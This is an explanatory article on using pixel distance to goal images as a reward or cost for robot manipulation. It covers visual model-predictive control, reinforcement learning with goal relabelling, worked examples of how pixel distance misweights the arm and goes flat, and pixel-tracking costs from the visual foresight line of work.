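# Pixel-distance rewards for image goals

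## Goal images as a reward

A goal image shows how a scene should look when a robot has finished its task. A person arranges the scene and photographs it, and the robot's software scores progress by how closely the current camera image matches the photograph. The simplest score compares the two images pixel by pixel. Robotics researchers have worked with image-specified tasks since the 1990s and still use goal images to control robot arms in 2026, although recent systems tend to compare numbers that a neural network computes from the images rather than the raw colours.

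For example, a camera above a table might show a robot arm and a cup near the left edge. Someone who wants the cup on the right moves it there by hand, takes a picture with the same camera, and puts the cup back. The robot receives only that picture, with no coordinates, no label for the cup, and no hint about which part of the picture matters. It must find arm movements that make the camera image look like the picture.

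### Why people specify tasks with pictures

*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) describes the older, hand-built chain of components a robot would use to push a cup of coffee across a table to a person. Software divides a 3D scan into objects, fits a shape model to each one, simulates the physics of pushing with estimated weights and friction, and then picks the movements. Errors early in the chain compound later. A small mistake about how much coffee is in the cup can lead the robot to push the cup too far above its centre of mass and spill the coffee. Stating the task with a goal image requires none of these components, not even an object detector.

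Rewards also take engineering, because some instrument has to measure progress on the task. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists instruments that earlier projects used: a thermal camera or a scale to measure pouring, motion capture to track a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each device serves one task. Rewards for handling rope and cloth are even harder to design. It is not obvious which measurements would show that a towel is folded, but it is easy to photograph a folded towel.

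Images also give every task the same format. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, had a robot handle both rigid objects and cloth with a single model that predicts camera images. An image keeps the same number of pixels when a second object appears on the table, whereas a list of object positions grows. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained on a simulated pushing task with two pucks always on the table, then tested with zero, one or two, and saw no drop in performance.

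The goal image can come from an image generator instead of a camera. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several systems that work this way, including SuSIE (2024), which edits the current camera image into a nearby subgoal, and DALL-E-Bot (2023), which generates the desired arrangement of the whole scene.

### Pixel distance and the terms around it

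A reward is a number that is higher when the robot is doing better. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that turns the current camera image into an action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal image as input, so one network can work for many goals.

Pixel distance is the cost at the centre of this subject. Write $I$ for the current image and $G$ for the goal image, each with $N$ positions and three colour values (red, green, blue) per position. Then

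$$D(I,G)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\ \sum_{c\in\{r,g,b\}}\left(I_{p,c}-G_{p,c}\right)^2 .$$

The software subtracts each colour value in the goal image from the matching value in the current image, squares the difference and adds the squares to get the distance $D$. A 64 × 64 image with three colour channels yields 12,288 differences. The reward is $-D$, and the distance is zero only when the two images are identical. The formula compares only colour values and has no term for objects such as a cup.

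Papers call this quantity pixel L2, pixel error or pixel MSE (mean squared error). Some sum the squared differences, others average them, and some then take a square root. These choices don't change which of two images is closer to the goal, but the square root can matter when rewards add up over time, because it shrinks large distances more than small ones.

Many systems apply the same distance formula to embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image, and it has fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. The latent distance between two images is the distance between their embeddings.

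### Planning with predicted images

One way to use a goal image is visual model-predictive control, in which the robot tries out actions in prediction before making any. In the version that Ebert and colleagues describe, the robot first gathers data by moving at random among objects, with nobody scoring the results. From these recordings a video-prediction model learns to generate the coming camera images, given the current image and a sequence of actions. Once the model is ready and a person has supplied a goal, the planner runs this loop:

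1. Draw a batch of action sequences, each a few steps long, from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.
2. Run the video-prediction model on each sequence to get the images it would lead to.
3. Compute a cost for each prediction, for example the pixel distance between its last image and the goal image.
4. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs and fit a new Gaussian to them.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the new Gaussian, and repeat the predicting, scoring and fitting for a set number of rounds.
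6. Send only the first action of the best sequence to the robot, take a new camera image, and plan again.

The sampling and refitting in this loop are the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that needs a score for each candidate but no gradients. In the cup example, most sequences in the first batch would wave the arm through empty air, and a few would nudge the cup to the right by chance. The refitted Gaussian shifts towards whichever sequences the cost ranks best, so the next batch contains more pushes only if the cost favours the sequences that moved the cup.

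Finn and Levine tested their planner on a real arm with 64 × 64 images. Before the first movement, the planner ran four rounds of 40 samples and kept the best 10 each time, for a total of 160 predicted futures. After that it had to issue a new command about every 200 milliseconds, so it ran a single round of 20. Each prediction covered three steps, or roughly 800 milliseconds, and the planner held one commanded action constant over all three to shrink the search further. Users specified the goal by choosing designated pixels on an object and marking where each should go, rather than by providing a goal image. Replacing that score with pixel distance to a goal image would change only the scoring step. Ebert and colleagues call pixel-wise error the naive choice for that step because of what else is in the image besides the object.

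Replanning after every action lets the robot recover from wrong predictions. Another advantage of sampling over more sophisticated optimisers is that the planner can discard any action outside the range the model was trained on, where its predictions would be least reliable.

The loop has changed little since then. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) still search with the cross-entropy method, execute one action and replan. Their model predicts embeddings, whereas the older ones predicted images, and the cost averages the squared differences over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each. This is the pixel formula with a network's outputs in place of colours. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), sampling methods like the cross-entropy method are still the main methods for searching over actions.

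Recent planners of this type run on physical robots. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), a planner encodes the goal image and scores each predicted final state by its distance from that encoding. It controls a robot hand that presses buttons and does small tasks such as moving fruit across a table. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports picking and placing with two Franka arms (a common research model) in different laboratories. The planner used three goal images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and spent 4, 10 and 4 time steps on them.

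### Learning with the score as reward

Reinforcement learning uses the same score without predicting any images. The robot acts, the camera records a new image, and the software computes a reward from that image and the goal image. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

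Nair and colleagues train a function $Q(s,a,g)$ that estimates this sum for taking action $a$ when the camera image is $s$ and the goal is $g$. After each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training pulls the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g),$$

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The policy in turn learns to choose actions with high estimates. Their main reward was minus the latent distance, with embeddings from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them), and minus the pixel MSE was one of the alternatives they tried.

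Because the reward needs only two images, the algorithm can take an old recording, swap in a different goal and recompute the reward. One push of the cup can therefore provide practice for any number of destinations. Nair and colleagues use this heavily, and they also let the robot practise on goals that the software samples itself. With both techniques, a real arm learned to reach the positions shown in goal images from about 10,000 samples, roughly an hour of movement.

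Planning and reinforcement learning can go wrong in different ways. A planner scores predicted images, so a blurry or mistaken prediction can get the best score even if the distance itself is sound. A reinforcement learner scores real camera images, but it makes thousands of attempts, so it has a good chance of finding any wrong arrangement that earns a high reward. Xie and colleagues saw something like this in simulated rope shaping with a learned success classifier as the reward. In most of the tasks that went badly, the learner had raised its reward but the rope was still in the wrong shape.

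### From visual servoing to deep learning

The idea of defining a robot's task by what its camera should see predates deep learning by two decades. In *Visual space task specification, planning and control*, Jägersand and Nelson (1995) proposed encoding tasks as desired perceptions instead of motor commands, and teaching a robot by giving it a sequence of images that illustrates the task. They wanted robots to work outside the factory, where nobody can measure everything in world coordinates beforehand.

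Three years later, Takahashi and Deguchi (1998), in *Image-based Control of Robot and Target Object Motions by Eigen Space Method*, studied a problem very close to the cup on the table. One arm carried the camera and a second arm held an object, and both had to return to where they were when the goal image was taken. The researchers took 61 images from different camera positions and 60 with the object in different places, and compressed them into 20 "eigen-images", patterns whose weighted sums approximate any picture of the scene. From these they derived eight patterns whose weights changed almost linearly with the positions of the camera and object. The controller compared the weights of the current image with those of the goal image, estimated how far off the camera and object were, moved both a little, and repeated the process with a new image. Deguchi and Takahashi (1999) presented work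 on the same problem at one of the main robotics conferences, in *Image-based simultaneous control of robot and target object motions by direct-image-interpretation method*.

Work of this kind belongs to visual servoing, which uses feedback from camera images to control a robot. In *Optimal Motion Control for Image-Based Visual Servoing by Decoupling Translation and Rotation*, Ishiyama and Deguchi (1999) noted that a controller that only reduces the difference from the goal image follows an unpredictable and sometimes very inefficient path.

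*Luminance* (Collewet and Marchand, 2010) uses pixel distance in its plain form. Its cost is half the squared difference in brightness between the current and desired images, summed over all 76,800 pixels, with no compression or feature tracking. From a start more than 20 centimetres off, the camera came to rest within about a third of a millimetre of its target along each axis. But the task was to position the camera itself, so any error in position shifted the whole image. Even then, the cost had narrow valleys, because sliding the camera sideways and turning it change the image in nearly the same way, and Collewet and Marchand had to design a control law to cope with them.

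Between 2011 and 2016, several groups learned compact embeddings of images and defined the objective with a goal image. Finn and Levine note that these methods either used simple synthetic images or did not generalize to new objects. They trained their own video-prediction model on 50,000 pushes that ten robot arms made among hundreds of objects. Planning with this model allowed a robot to push objects that were not in the training data, but the task was specified with designated pixels instead of a goal image. Goal images returned to this line of work in 2018, when Ebert and colleagues included them as one of three ways to specify a task for such a planner, and Nair and colleagues used them as input to reinforcement learning.

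### Whether the picture is right and whether the distance is right

In the same year, Xie and colleagues separated two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the image conveys what the person wants. Someone may want the fork to the right of the plate and not care where on the table the pair ends up, but a photograph fixes the positions of both objects and the pose of the arm. If the robot puts the fork to the right of the plate 20 centimetres further along, it has done what the person wanted but still fails to match the photograph. Using several photographs helps somewhat. In their comparisons, Xie and colleagues supplied five and measured pixel distance to the nearest one, but five examples still do not specify the relation they share.

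The other difficulty is that the distance may not measure closeness to the photograph. Even if the photograph shows exactly the right thing, the distance may not fall as the cup approaches its place. Taking a better photograph does not fix a distance that ignores the cup, and improving the distance still leaves open which parts of the photograph the person meant.

"Closeness" is ambiguous, since a scene can look nearly finished and still need many more actions. Mylonas and Spyropoulos show this with a simulated ball in two rooms joined by a doorway. With plain latent distance as the cost, the planner reached the goal in 21 of 25 trials when the ball started in the same room as its target, but in only 6 of 25 when it started in the other room. The goal image was unambiguous in every trial. A ball just across the wall from its target produces an image much like the goal image, but the route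 through the doorway can make the cost rise before it falls, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead won't take it.

Success rates in this literature therefore need careful interpretation, because they don't show why trials failed. Xie and colleagues examined the failures of their own classifier-based method at arranging pairs of objects on a real table. In the single-task trials, they traced about half of the failures to the planner or the video-prediction model, even though the score had been adequate.

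## What squared pixel distance rewards

A small example shows most of what goes wrong with pixel distance. A grey camera image of 64 × 64 pixels, with brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shows a plain table, a square object 6 pixels wide, and a robot arm that fills a square 20 pixels wide. The object and the arm are both 0.5 darker than the table. The goal image shows the same table with the object somewhere else. The squared distances below are sums over pixels rather than averages, which keeps the numbers readable.

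### Area times squared contrast

If the arm is exactly where the goal image shows it but the object is still far from its destination, the two images differ in two patches. Where the object lies now, the camera image has 36 dark pixels and the goal image has bare table. Each pixel contributes 0.5² = 0.25, so the patch adds 9 to the squared distance. At the destination, the goal image has the object and the camera image has bare table, which adds another 9. The other 4,024 pixels add nothing, so the squared distance is 18.

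Because the cost is a sum over pixels, it splits into separate contributions from any set of regions that together make up the image:

$$S=\sum_{p}(I_p-G_p)^2=\sum_{k}A_k\,m_k ,$$

where $A_k$ is the number of pixels in region $k$ and $m_k$ is the mean squared difference inside it. For a plain object with area $A$ and contrast $c$ against the table, the cost of being entirely out of place is $2Ac^2$. Its importance to the task does not enter. Since the contrast is squared, an object half as dark against the table would cost only 4.5, and a black object 3 pixels wide on a white table would cost 18, as much as the grey one with four times its area. An object that matches the table's colour costs nothing wherever it is. Colour images follow the same rule, with $c^2$ now the sum of the squared contrasts in red, green and blue.

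The arm covers 400 pixels, so small errors in its pose add a lot to the squared distance. If it is 2 pixels too far to the right, it leaves a strip of table 2 pixels wide and 20 tall uncovered on one side and covers an equal strip on the other. Those 80 pixels add 20 to the squared distance. The total is therefore 20 when the object is exactly in place and the arm is 2 pixels off, but only 18 when the arm matches the goal image perfectly and the robot has not touched the object. A planner that minimises pixel distance chooses the second outcome, even though the robot has done nothing useful.

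The break-even point is an arm error of 1.8 pixels, less than 3 per cent of the image width. Placing the object correctly scores higher only if the arm error is smaller than that, so the robot must also reproduce the arm's pose almost exactly, which the person who took the photograph probably never cared about. Ebert and colleagues describe the same failure as common on real robots, with shadows adding to the area that the arm takes up. Even a brightness change of 0.066 across the whole image, too slight to matter to the task, would lower the score as much as the misplaced object does.

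The arm's weight in the squared pixel distance also makes that distance rise on the way to the goal. Suppose the arm starts in its goal pose, 15 pixels to the side of the object. Each pixel of sideways movement adds 10, so the distance rises from 18 to 168 before the arm touches the object. Pushing the object into place removes at most 18, and the other 150 disappears only when the arm returns to its starting pose. The push therefore looks worthwhile only if the planner predicts the entire trip, out and back. Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that, for detours in general, a planner that looks further ahead has to search more action sequences, and its model's prediction errors accumulate.

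### Where the distance goes flat

If the arm is in its goal pose and only the object is out of place, $d$ pixels to the side of its destination, two strips of $6d$ pixels each fail to match, and the cost is $3d$. At 6 pixels the object no longer overlaps its destination and the cost reaches 18. It stays at 18 beyond that distance, so the cost is the same at 7 pixels as at 40.

The reason is visible when the square is multiplied out. Write $f$ and $g$ for the current and goal images after subtracting the plain table, so that only the object is left. Then

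$$\|f-g\|^2=\|f\|^2+\|g\|^2-2\langle f,g\rangle ,$$

where $\langle f,g\rangle$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. The first two terms are fixed by the object's size and contrast, 9 each in the example. Only the last term depends on where the object is, and it is zero whenever the two positions don't overlap. For offsets $d_x$ and $d_y$ of less than 6 pixels, the cost of the square object is

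$$S=18-\tfrac12\,(6-|d_x|)(6-|d_y|).$$

Under this formula, an object in the right row but 6 pixels to the side gets no credit for the row. An object 5 pixels off both horizontally and vertically receives a penalty of 17.5, almost the full amount, because only one of its pixels overlaps the destination.

Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, prove that when a round, smooth shape slides across an otherwise empty image, the distance between the original and shifted images depends only on the length of the shift. This distance approaches a constant as the two shapes separate. If the shape is scaled so that its squared values sum to 1, the constant is √2, because each shape contributes 1 to the squared distance.

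The same effect occurs in inverse rendering, a computer graphics technique that recovers a scene's layout by adjusting it until a generated picture matches a reference. Fischer and Ritschel (2022), in *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing*, give the example of a circle that has to move onto a reference circle. Software that follows the gradient of the image difference succeeds only if the circles overlap at the start. Otherwise the gradient is zero, and two different wrong positions get identical scores. Rotation can also produce such a plateau. When a mug's handle is hidden behind the mug, small turns leave the picture unchanged, so the error doesn't indicate which way to turn it.

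The cross-entropy planner works without gradients, but some of its candidates must score better than others. If the object is 30 pixels from its destination and none of the sampled action sequences makes it overlap that destination, the object adds the same penalty of 18 to every candidate. The planner then keeps sequences based on the arm's pixels alone and samples the next batch around those arm movements. More samples help only if at least one of them pushes the object far enough to overlap its destination.

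Real tables are not uniform, so the reward varies even within the flat region, and it can favor moving the object the wrong way. Suppose part of the table is darker, so that the object's contrast there is 0.3 instead of 0.5. When the object lies on that part, its absence from the destination adds 9 to the squared distance and its presence on the dark patch adds only 36 × 0.09 = 3.24, for a total of about 12.2. The total elsewhere on the table is 18, so moving the object to the dark patch reduces the distance by nearly 6 just because the object is harder to see there.

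Pushing the object out of the camera's view lowers the penalty further, to 9, because the misplaced patch disappears from the image. Hiding it behind the arm has the same effect if the arm is in its goal pose. An object 3 pixels from its destination also gets a penalty of 9, so a vanished object scores better than one 4 pixels away. These results are calculated from the formula rather than taken from reports of robot behaviour, but a reinforcement learner could find such positions by trial and error.

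### The flat region in simulated tasks

In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) plotted pixel distance over a successful run. The policy applies forces to a ball in a simulated arena, seen from above in 64 × 64 images, to move it to the position shown in a goal image. A wall blocks three quarters of the line between the arena's two halves. In the plotted run, the ball reached the goal after 4 seconds and stayed there with small oscillations.

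For those 4 seconds the pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level, and it fell only when the ball was close to the goal. The policy acted ten times a second, so about 40 actions moved the ball toward the goal without a clear drop in pixel distance. Florensa and colleagues had trained the policy without pixel distance. A learner that depended on it would have received almost no feedback about which of those actions had helped.

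After the ball arrived, the distance did not reach zero because the images never matched exactly. Florensa and colleagues also criticize the distance for this, but it is the lesser problem. A constant remaining distance does not change which image ranks closest to the goal, although it makes a threshold for success hard to choose. The plot shows only one run, but they report similar plots for their other two environments, an arena without the wall and a simulated arm.

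In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) quantified the flat region by comparing three images of a green ball in a U-shaped maze, with the ball at positions a, b and c. Position c is four times as far from a as b is. They measured the distance between the images for a and b, and between those for a and c, as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.

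| Measure | a to b | a to c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Pixel distance | 4.102 | 4.178 | 0.982 |
| Embedding trained only to reconstruct images | 0.180 | 0.0153 | 11.76 |
| Embedding also trained to predict the effects of actions | 1.092 | 2.255 | 0.484 |

The pixel distances differ by less than 2 per cent, about as the overlap formula predicts for a small ball that has moved clear of its old position. The order is still correct, so a planner choosing between these two images would choose the nearer one. But the margin is so small that moderate noise or a slight change elsewhere in the picture could easily reverse the order. The reconstruction embedding got the order wrong, putting the far position closer than the near one. Zhao and colleagues chose this triplet to motivate their own method, and three images can't establish how often each measure fails.

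Distances in learned embeddings can also stop increasing at long range. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that squared latent distance in one simulated two-room environment stopped rising at about 80 units of true distance and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score.

### Blurring and lower resolution

One remedy for the flat region is to blur both images before comparing them. Blurring spreads the object over a wider area, so its current and goal positions overlap from further away. *An Iterative Image Registration Technique with an Application to Stereo Vision* (Lucas and Kanade, 1981) describes the benefit and drawback of this smoothing. Its method aligns two images by repeatedly estimating the shift between them from the slopes in brightness. For two sine waves, the method finds the right shift if the starting error is less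 than half a wavelength. Smoothing removes short wavelengths, so the method tolerates larger starting errors, but the loss of detail makes the final match less accurate. If the smoothing window is much larger than the object, the object may disappear.

Sharp edges are another reason to blur. For a dark disk on a white background, Donoho and Grimes show that the unsquared distance is the square root of the area where the original and shifted disks don't overlap. For a small shift, that area grows in proportion to the shift, so the distance grows with the shift's square root. In the worked example the distance is $\sqrt{3d}$, so the first pixel of error adds 1.73 and the second adds only 0.72. The squared distance rises by 3 per pixel, with a sharp corner at zero instead of a rounded bottom.

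In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) studied how sharp edges affect search methods that rely on calculus. They treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. As a shape slides across the picture, these points trace out a surface, and if the shape has sharp edges, the surface has no well-defined slope anywhere. Newton's method uses slopes to move towards a minimum, so it fails in general. Blurring the images makes the surface smooth, so the researchers start with a heavy blur, take a step, and repeat with less blur each time.

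In their test, the method had to find a disk in a 256 × 256 image, starting about 39 pixels off in one direction and 49 in the other. Two steps brought both errors below 0.4 pixels. It still came within 0.3 pixels when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2, twice the difference between black and white. When summed over many pixels, noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel adds nearly the same amount to every comparison, so it largely cancels when the software ranks positions. But the software in this test could draw the disk anywhere and had nothing else to match, whereas a robot gets only the images its own movements produce, and its arm appears in all of them.

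Blurring has mixed effects in the worked example. The table below gives squared pixel distances for the original images, for a low-resolution version that averages each block of 8 × 8 pixels, and for a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The low-resolution distances count each block 64 times to keep the scale comparable. They apply when the object fits inside one block and the arm's upper left corner is at a block's corner.

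| Images compared | Object fully misplaced | Arm 2 pixels off | Arm fully misplaced | Break-even arm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 20 | 200 | 1.8 pixels |
| 8 × 8 blocks averaged | 10.1 | 4.5 | 162 | 3 pixels |
| Gaussian blur | 2.7 | 2.2 | 120 | 2.2 pixels |

In both versions, the placed object with the arm 2 pixels off now scores better than the untouched object with the arm exactly in position, reversing the original comparison. Blurring smooths the sharp corner in the distance curve at zero arm error, so a small arm error adds much less distance than before. The reversal is fragile, though, because an arm error of slightly more than 3 pixels in the low-resolution version, or 2.2 in the blurred one, restores the original ranking.

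When errors are large, blurring makes the arm outweigh the object even more, because it weakens small objects more than large ones. In the original images, a fully misplaced arm adds 11 times as much to the squared distance as a fully misplaced object. The ratio rises to 16 after averaging into blocks and to 44 after the Gaussian blur. This is a milder form of the vanishing objects that Lucas and Kanade warned about.

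The flat region shrinks but does not go away. With the Gaussian blur, the object's contribution to the squared distance reaches 90 per cent of its maximum at about 13 pixels of displacement, compared with 5.4 pixels in the original. Beyond that it soon becomes effectively flat. Low resolution also adds a flat spot at the goal, because an object 6 pixels wide can move up to 2 pixels inside an 8-pixel block without changing any block's average. Once the object lies wholly inside another block, its contribution is the same whether that block is next to the goal or in the far corner of the image.

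Fischer and Ritschel avoid some of this by blurring the scene's parameters instead of its pixels. Their software generates pictures with the circle or mug in many slightly different poses and averages them, starting with a wide spread and narrowing it as the match improves. Distant positions then influence the score, and the blur applies only to the parameter the software is trying to find. But the software needs a specification of which object to adjust and a way to redraw the scene with that object moved. A robot with only a goal image lacks this information.

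### Rescaling the distance

Some systems turn the distance into a reward between 0 and 1. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, used

$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{\|s-g\|^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

as one of their comparison methods, where $s$ is the final image, $g$ is the goal image and $\sigma$ is a constant that they tuned separately for each environment. A perfect match earns 1, and the reward approaches 0 as the distance grows.

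This function always decreases as the distance increases, so it cannot change how any two images rank. With $\sigma=6$, the untouched object with the perfect arm gets a reward of 0.050, and the placed object with the arm 2 pixels off gets 0.036. The reward is also still flat, at 0.050, for every position outside the overlap. A planner that compares single predicted images would make the same choices as before.

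Reinforcement learning is different because it averages rewards over many attempts. One policy might always leave the object untouched, at a distance of 18 from the goal image, while another matches the image perfectly half the time and otherwise ends at a distance of 40. The second policy has the higher average distance, 20, so the first ranks higher under plain distance. With the exponential reward, the second averages about 0.50 and the first only 0.05. Rescaling can therefore rank a policy that sometimes succeeds above one that reliably does nothing. A small $\sigma$ strengthens this effect but leaves almost no reward away from the goal, whereas a large one makes the reward act much like plain distance.

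Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the rescaled reward in two Atari games, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The policy had to bring a submarine or a small human figure to the position shown in a goal image, to within 10 per cent of the playable area in each direction. The researchers' own method, which uses a learned reward, reached a large fraction of the goals. Neither the pixel reward nor the other comparison methods learned to reach them reliably, although they used the same policy network and the same relabelling of old attempts. The researchers suspect that the failed rewards were too closely tied to visual similarity. The experiment does not separate the effect of the small figure from that of the flat region, and *Seaquest* also has fish that the player can't control. In simulated control tasks, the learned reward beat the alternatives on several tasks but not all.

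## Tracking chosen pixels instead of comparing whole images

A planner that scores only the position of a point on the cup does not have to trade off matching the arm against matching the cup. Finn and Levine do this with designated pixels. The user clicks on the cup and on its destination, and the planner favours action sequences predicted to bring the clicked point closest to that destination. A group at Berkeley developed the method in several papers up to 2019 under the name visual foresight.

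The "pixel distance cost" of Ebert and colleagues is the distance within the image between the tracked point and its destination, so a value of 15 means that the point is 15 pixels from where it should be. The name is confusing because the pixel distance between a camera image and a goal image measures colour differences, which this cost does not use. Calling it the pixel-tracking cost avoids this confusion.

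### How the planner follows a point

The method relies on the way these video-prediction models make their images. The network builds each new image by moving pixels from the previous one. For every position $x$ in the next image, it outputs weights $w_t(x,y)$ that set how much of the colour at position $y$ to copy there. The planner can apply the same weights to a map of where the clicked point might be. This map, $P_0$, starts with probability 1 at the click and 0 everywhere else:

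$$\hat I_{t+1}(x)=\sum_y w_t(x,y)\,\hat I_t(y),\qquad P_{t+1}(x)\propto\sum_y w_t(x,y)\,P_t(y).$$

The planner rescales the map after each step so that it sums to 1. If the network predicts that a push will carry the cup's pixels to the right, the probability moves right with them. Nobody has to label objects or motion, because the network learns to move the cup's pixels in order to predict the next image well.

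Finn and Levine scored each action sequence by the predicted probability that a designated pixel would be at its destination after the last step. With several designated pixels, they added the log probabilities. They could then request a rotation by clicking on both ends of an object and giving the two points opposite directions. In ten pushing tasks with images 64 pixels wide, the points started an average of 5.1 pixels from their destinations and finished 2.5 pixels away. The best of three simpler controllers, which pushed along the line from the object to its destination, finished 3.2 pixels away.

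Those pushes were short, which hid a weakness in the score. When the destination lies further away than the object can travel within the predicted steps, the probability there is close to zero for every candidate. The score is then as flat as pixel distance is without overlap. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections*, replaced it with the expected distance to the destination $d_g$, summed over the $T$ predicted steps:

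$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_x P_t(x)\,\lVert x-d_g\rVert .$$

Suppose the object from the worked example, a square 6 pixels wide, is 30 pixels from its destination. One action sequence leaves the object where it is and keeps the arm in its goal pose. Another pushes the object 5 pixels closer but leaves the arm 15 pixels from its goal pose. Pixel distance is 18 for the first outcome and about 168 for the second, so it favours leaving the object unmoved. The expected distance between the chosen pixel and its destination at the last step is 30 for the first sequence and 25 for the second. If the network assigns 40 per cent of the probability to the old position and the rest to the new one, the expected distance for the second sequence is 27, which is still lower than the first. The probability at the destination is zero for both sequences.

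Ebert and colleagues tested the two scores on a real robot with 20 combinations of object and goal. They used the same video-prediction model throughout and changed only the score. For objects from the training data, the mean final distance was 25.9 pixels with the old score and 9.2 with the expected distance. For new objects, it fell from 24.6 to 17.5 pixels. Results varied widely between tasks, with standard deviations of 7 to 12 pixels.

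### What the cost leaves out

The pixel-tracking cost has no term for the colour of the table, the shadows or the pose of the arm. A distractor can change the cost only by changing the predicted motion of the clicked point, such as by blocking its path. In the 2017 experiments, clutter did not hurt performance as long as the object had a free path to its goal. To keep an obstacle in place, the user clicked on it and set its current position as its goal, so that moving it raised the cost. Without this second click, the planner could not find a way to push the object around the obstacle, because the predictions became very uncertain once one object hit another.

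*Robustness via Retrying* (Ebert, Dasari and colleagues, 2018) considers a cost based on motion instead of colour, which aligns the whole predicted image with the goal image and averages how far the pixels have to move. When the alignment works, this cost falls as an object moves towards its goal, even from far away. But it still favours the arm, because most of the pixels that have to move may belong to it. The user's click removes this weighting by area, so one point on a small cup counts as much as one point on a large box.

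The cost falls steadily as the object approaches its destination, but it does not depend on where the arm is until the arm moves the object. All sequences that miss the object get the same cost, so the planner needs at least one sample in the batch that makes contact and pushes the object the right way. One of the two main failures Ebert and colleagues reported in 2017 was that, for distant goals, the planner sometimes found no sequence that brought the point closer. Drawing more samples helped in some cases but slowed planning down.

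Xie, Ebert and colleagues (2019) faced a harder version of the problem in *Improvisation through Physical Understanding*, where a robot had to use tools. The user clicked on several pieces of rubbish and marked where they should go, such as a dustpan. The cost function summed the distances between the clicked points and their goals, with no term for the tool. To reduce this sum much, the robot first had to pick up a scraper or brush, which rarely happens when actions are sampled at random. The researchers therefore trained a second network on 1,200 human demonstrations to propose the first batch of actions.

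With these proposals, the rubbish ended up on average 6.4 centimetres from its destination over ten tasks with familiar tools, compared with 15.5 centimetres when the planner used the same cost function and video-prediction model but a random first batch. For ten tasks with unfamiliar tools, the averages were 5.6 and 13.0 centimetres. A correct cost function was therefore not enough. In one pair of trials, the planner swept two objects with a tool but pushed a single object directly, although the cost function had no term for either method.

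### When the arm hides the point

The most damaging errors occur when the tracked point slips off the object. In one test by Finn and Levine, the robot was supposed to leave a can where it stood. The arm passed in front of the can, the estimated position of the tracked point shifted, and the arm later bumped into the can. More generally, once the arm covers the object, the tracked point can end up on the arm, and the planner then moves the arm to the destination instead of the object, which is the same failure that occurs when comparing whole images.

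The same error can occur inside a prediction. The early model built each image only from the one before it, so when the predicted arm passed over an object, the object's pixels were gone. The probability map then travelled with the arm. The remedy from 2017 is a skip connection, which lets the network copy pixels from the last real camera image, $I_0$, at every predicted step:

$$\hat I_{t+1}=M_0\,I_0+\sum_i M_i\,\tilde I_t^{(i)} .$$

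Here $\tilde I_t^{(i)}$ are versions of the previous predicted image that the network has shifted differently, and the masks $M$ set how much each one contributes at each pixel. When the arm moves away, the network can restore the object from $I_0$, and the probability at the object's position rises again. This simple version assumes that a hidden object stays still during the predicted steps.

Ebert and colleagues tested skip connections on tasks in which the robot had to push one object around another without moving the second. With skip connections, new objects got 10.6 pixels closer to their destinations on average, compared with 0.83 pixels for the older model. For objects from the training data, the gains were 8.2 pixels with skip connections and 3.5 with the older model. The later summary of this work omits this smaller gap. The obstacles moved by about 1 to 1.5 pixels with either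 model. The test covered only eight arrangements. In the ordinary pushing benchmark, where nothing blocked the view, skip connections did not improve results.

Longer or repeated occlusions still made the planner lose the point. Ebert and colleagues name the need to keep every target object visible as a main limitation of visual foresight. This requirement rules out tasks such as putting an object into a box and closing the lid.

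### Finding the point again during a long push

After each action, the planner needs the point's current position to predict where it will go next. Finn and Levine updated the position with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moved between the last two camera images. The 2017 system used the video-prediction model's forecast from the previous step. Neither method checks the result against the original click, so small errors add up and the point can drift off the object during a long push.

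*Robustness via Retrying* addresses this with a registration network, which takes two images and estimates, for every pixel in one, where the matching pixel lies in the other. The network compares the current image $I_t$ with the start image $I_0$ and with a goal image $I_g$, in which the user has also marked the object. The planner reads the result only at the marked points, $d_0$ and $d_g$:

$$\hat d_{0,t}=d_0+F_{0\leftarrow t}(d_0),\qquad \hat d_{g,t}=d_g+F_{g\leftarrow t}(d_g).$$

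Each $F$ is a displacement in pixels. In practice, the planner takes the median displacement over a small neighbourhood to steady the estimate. The network learns from the same unlabelled recordings as the video-prediction model. Training picks two images from one recording, warps each to resemble the other, and penalises the remaining colour differences and any abrupt changes in the displacements. The images are one time step apart at first and up to eight steps apart later.

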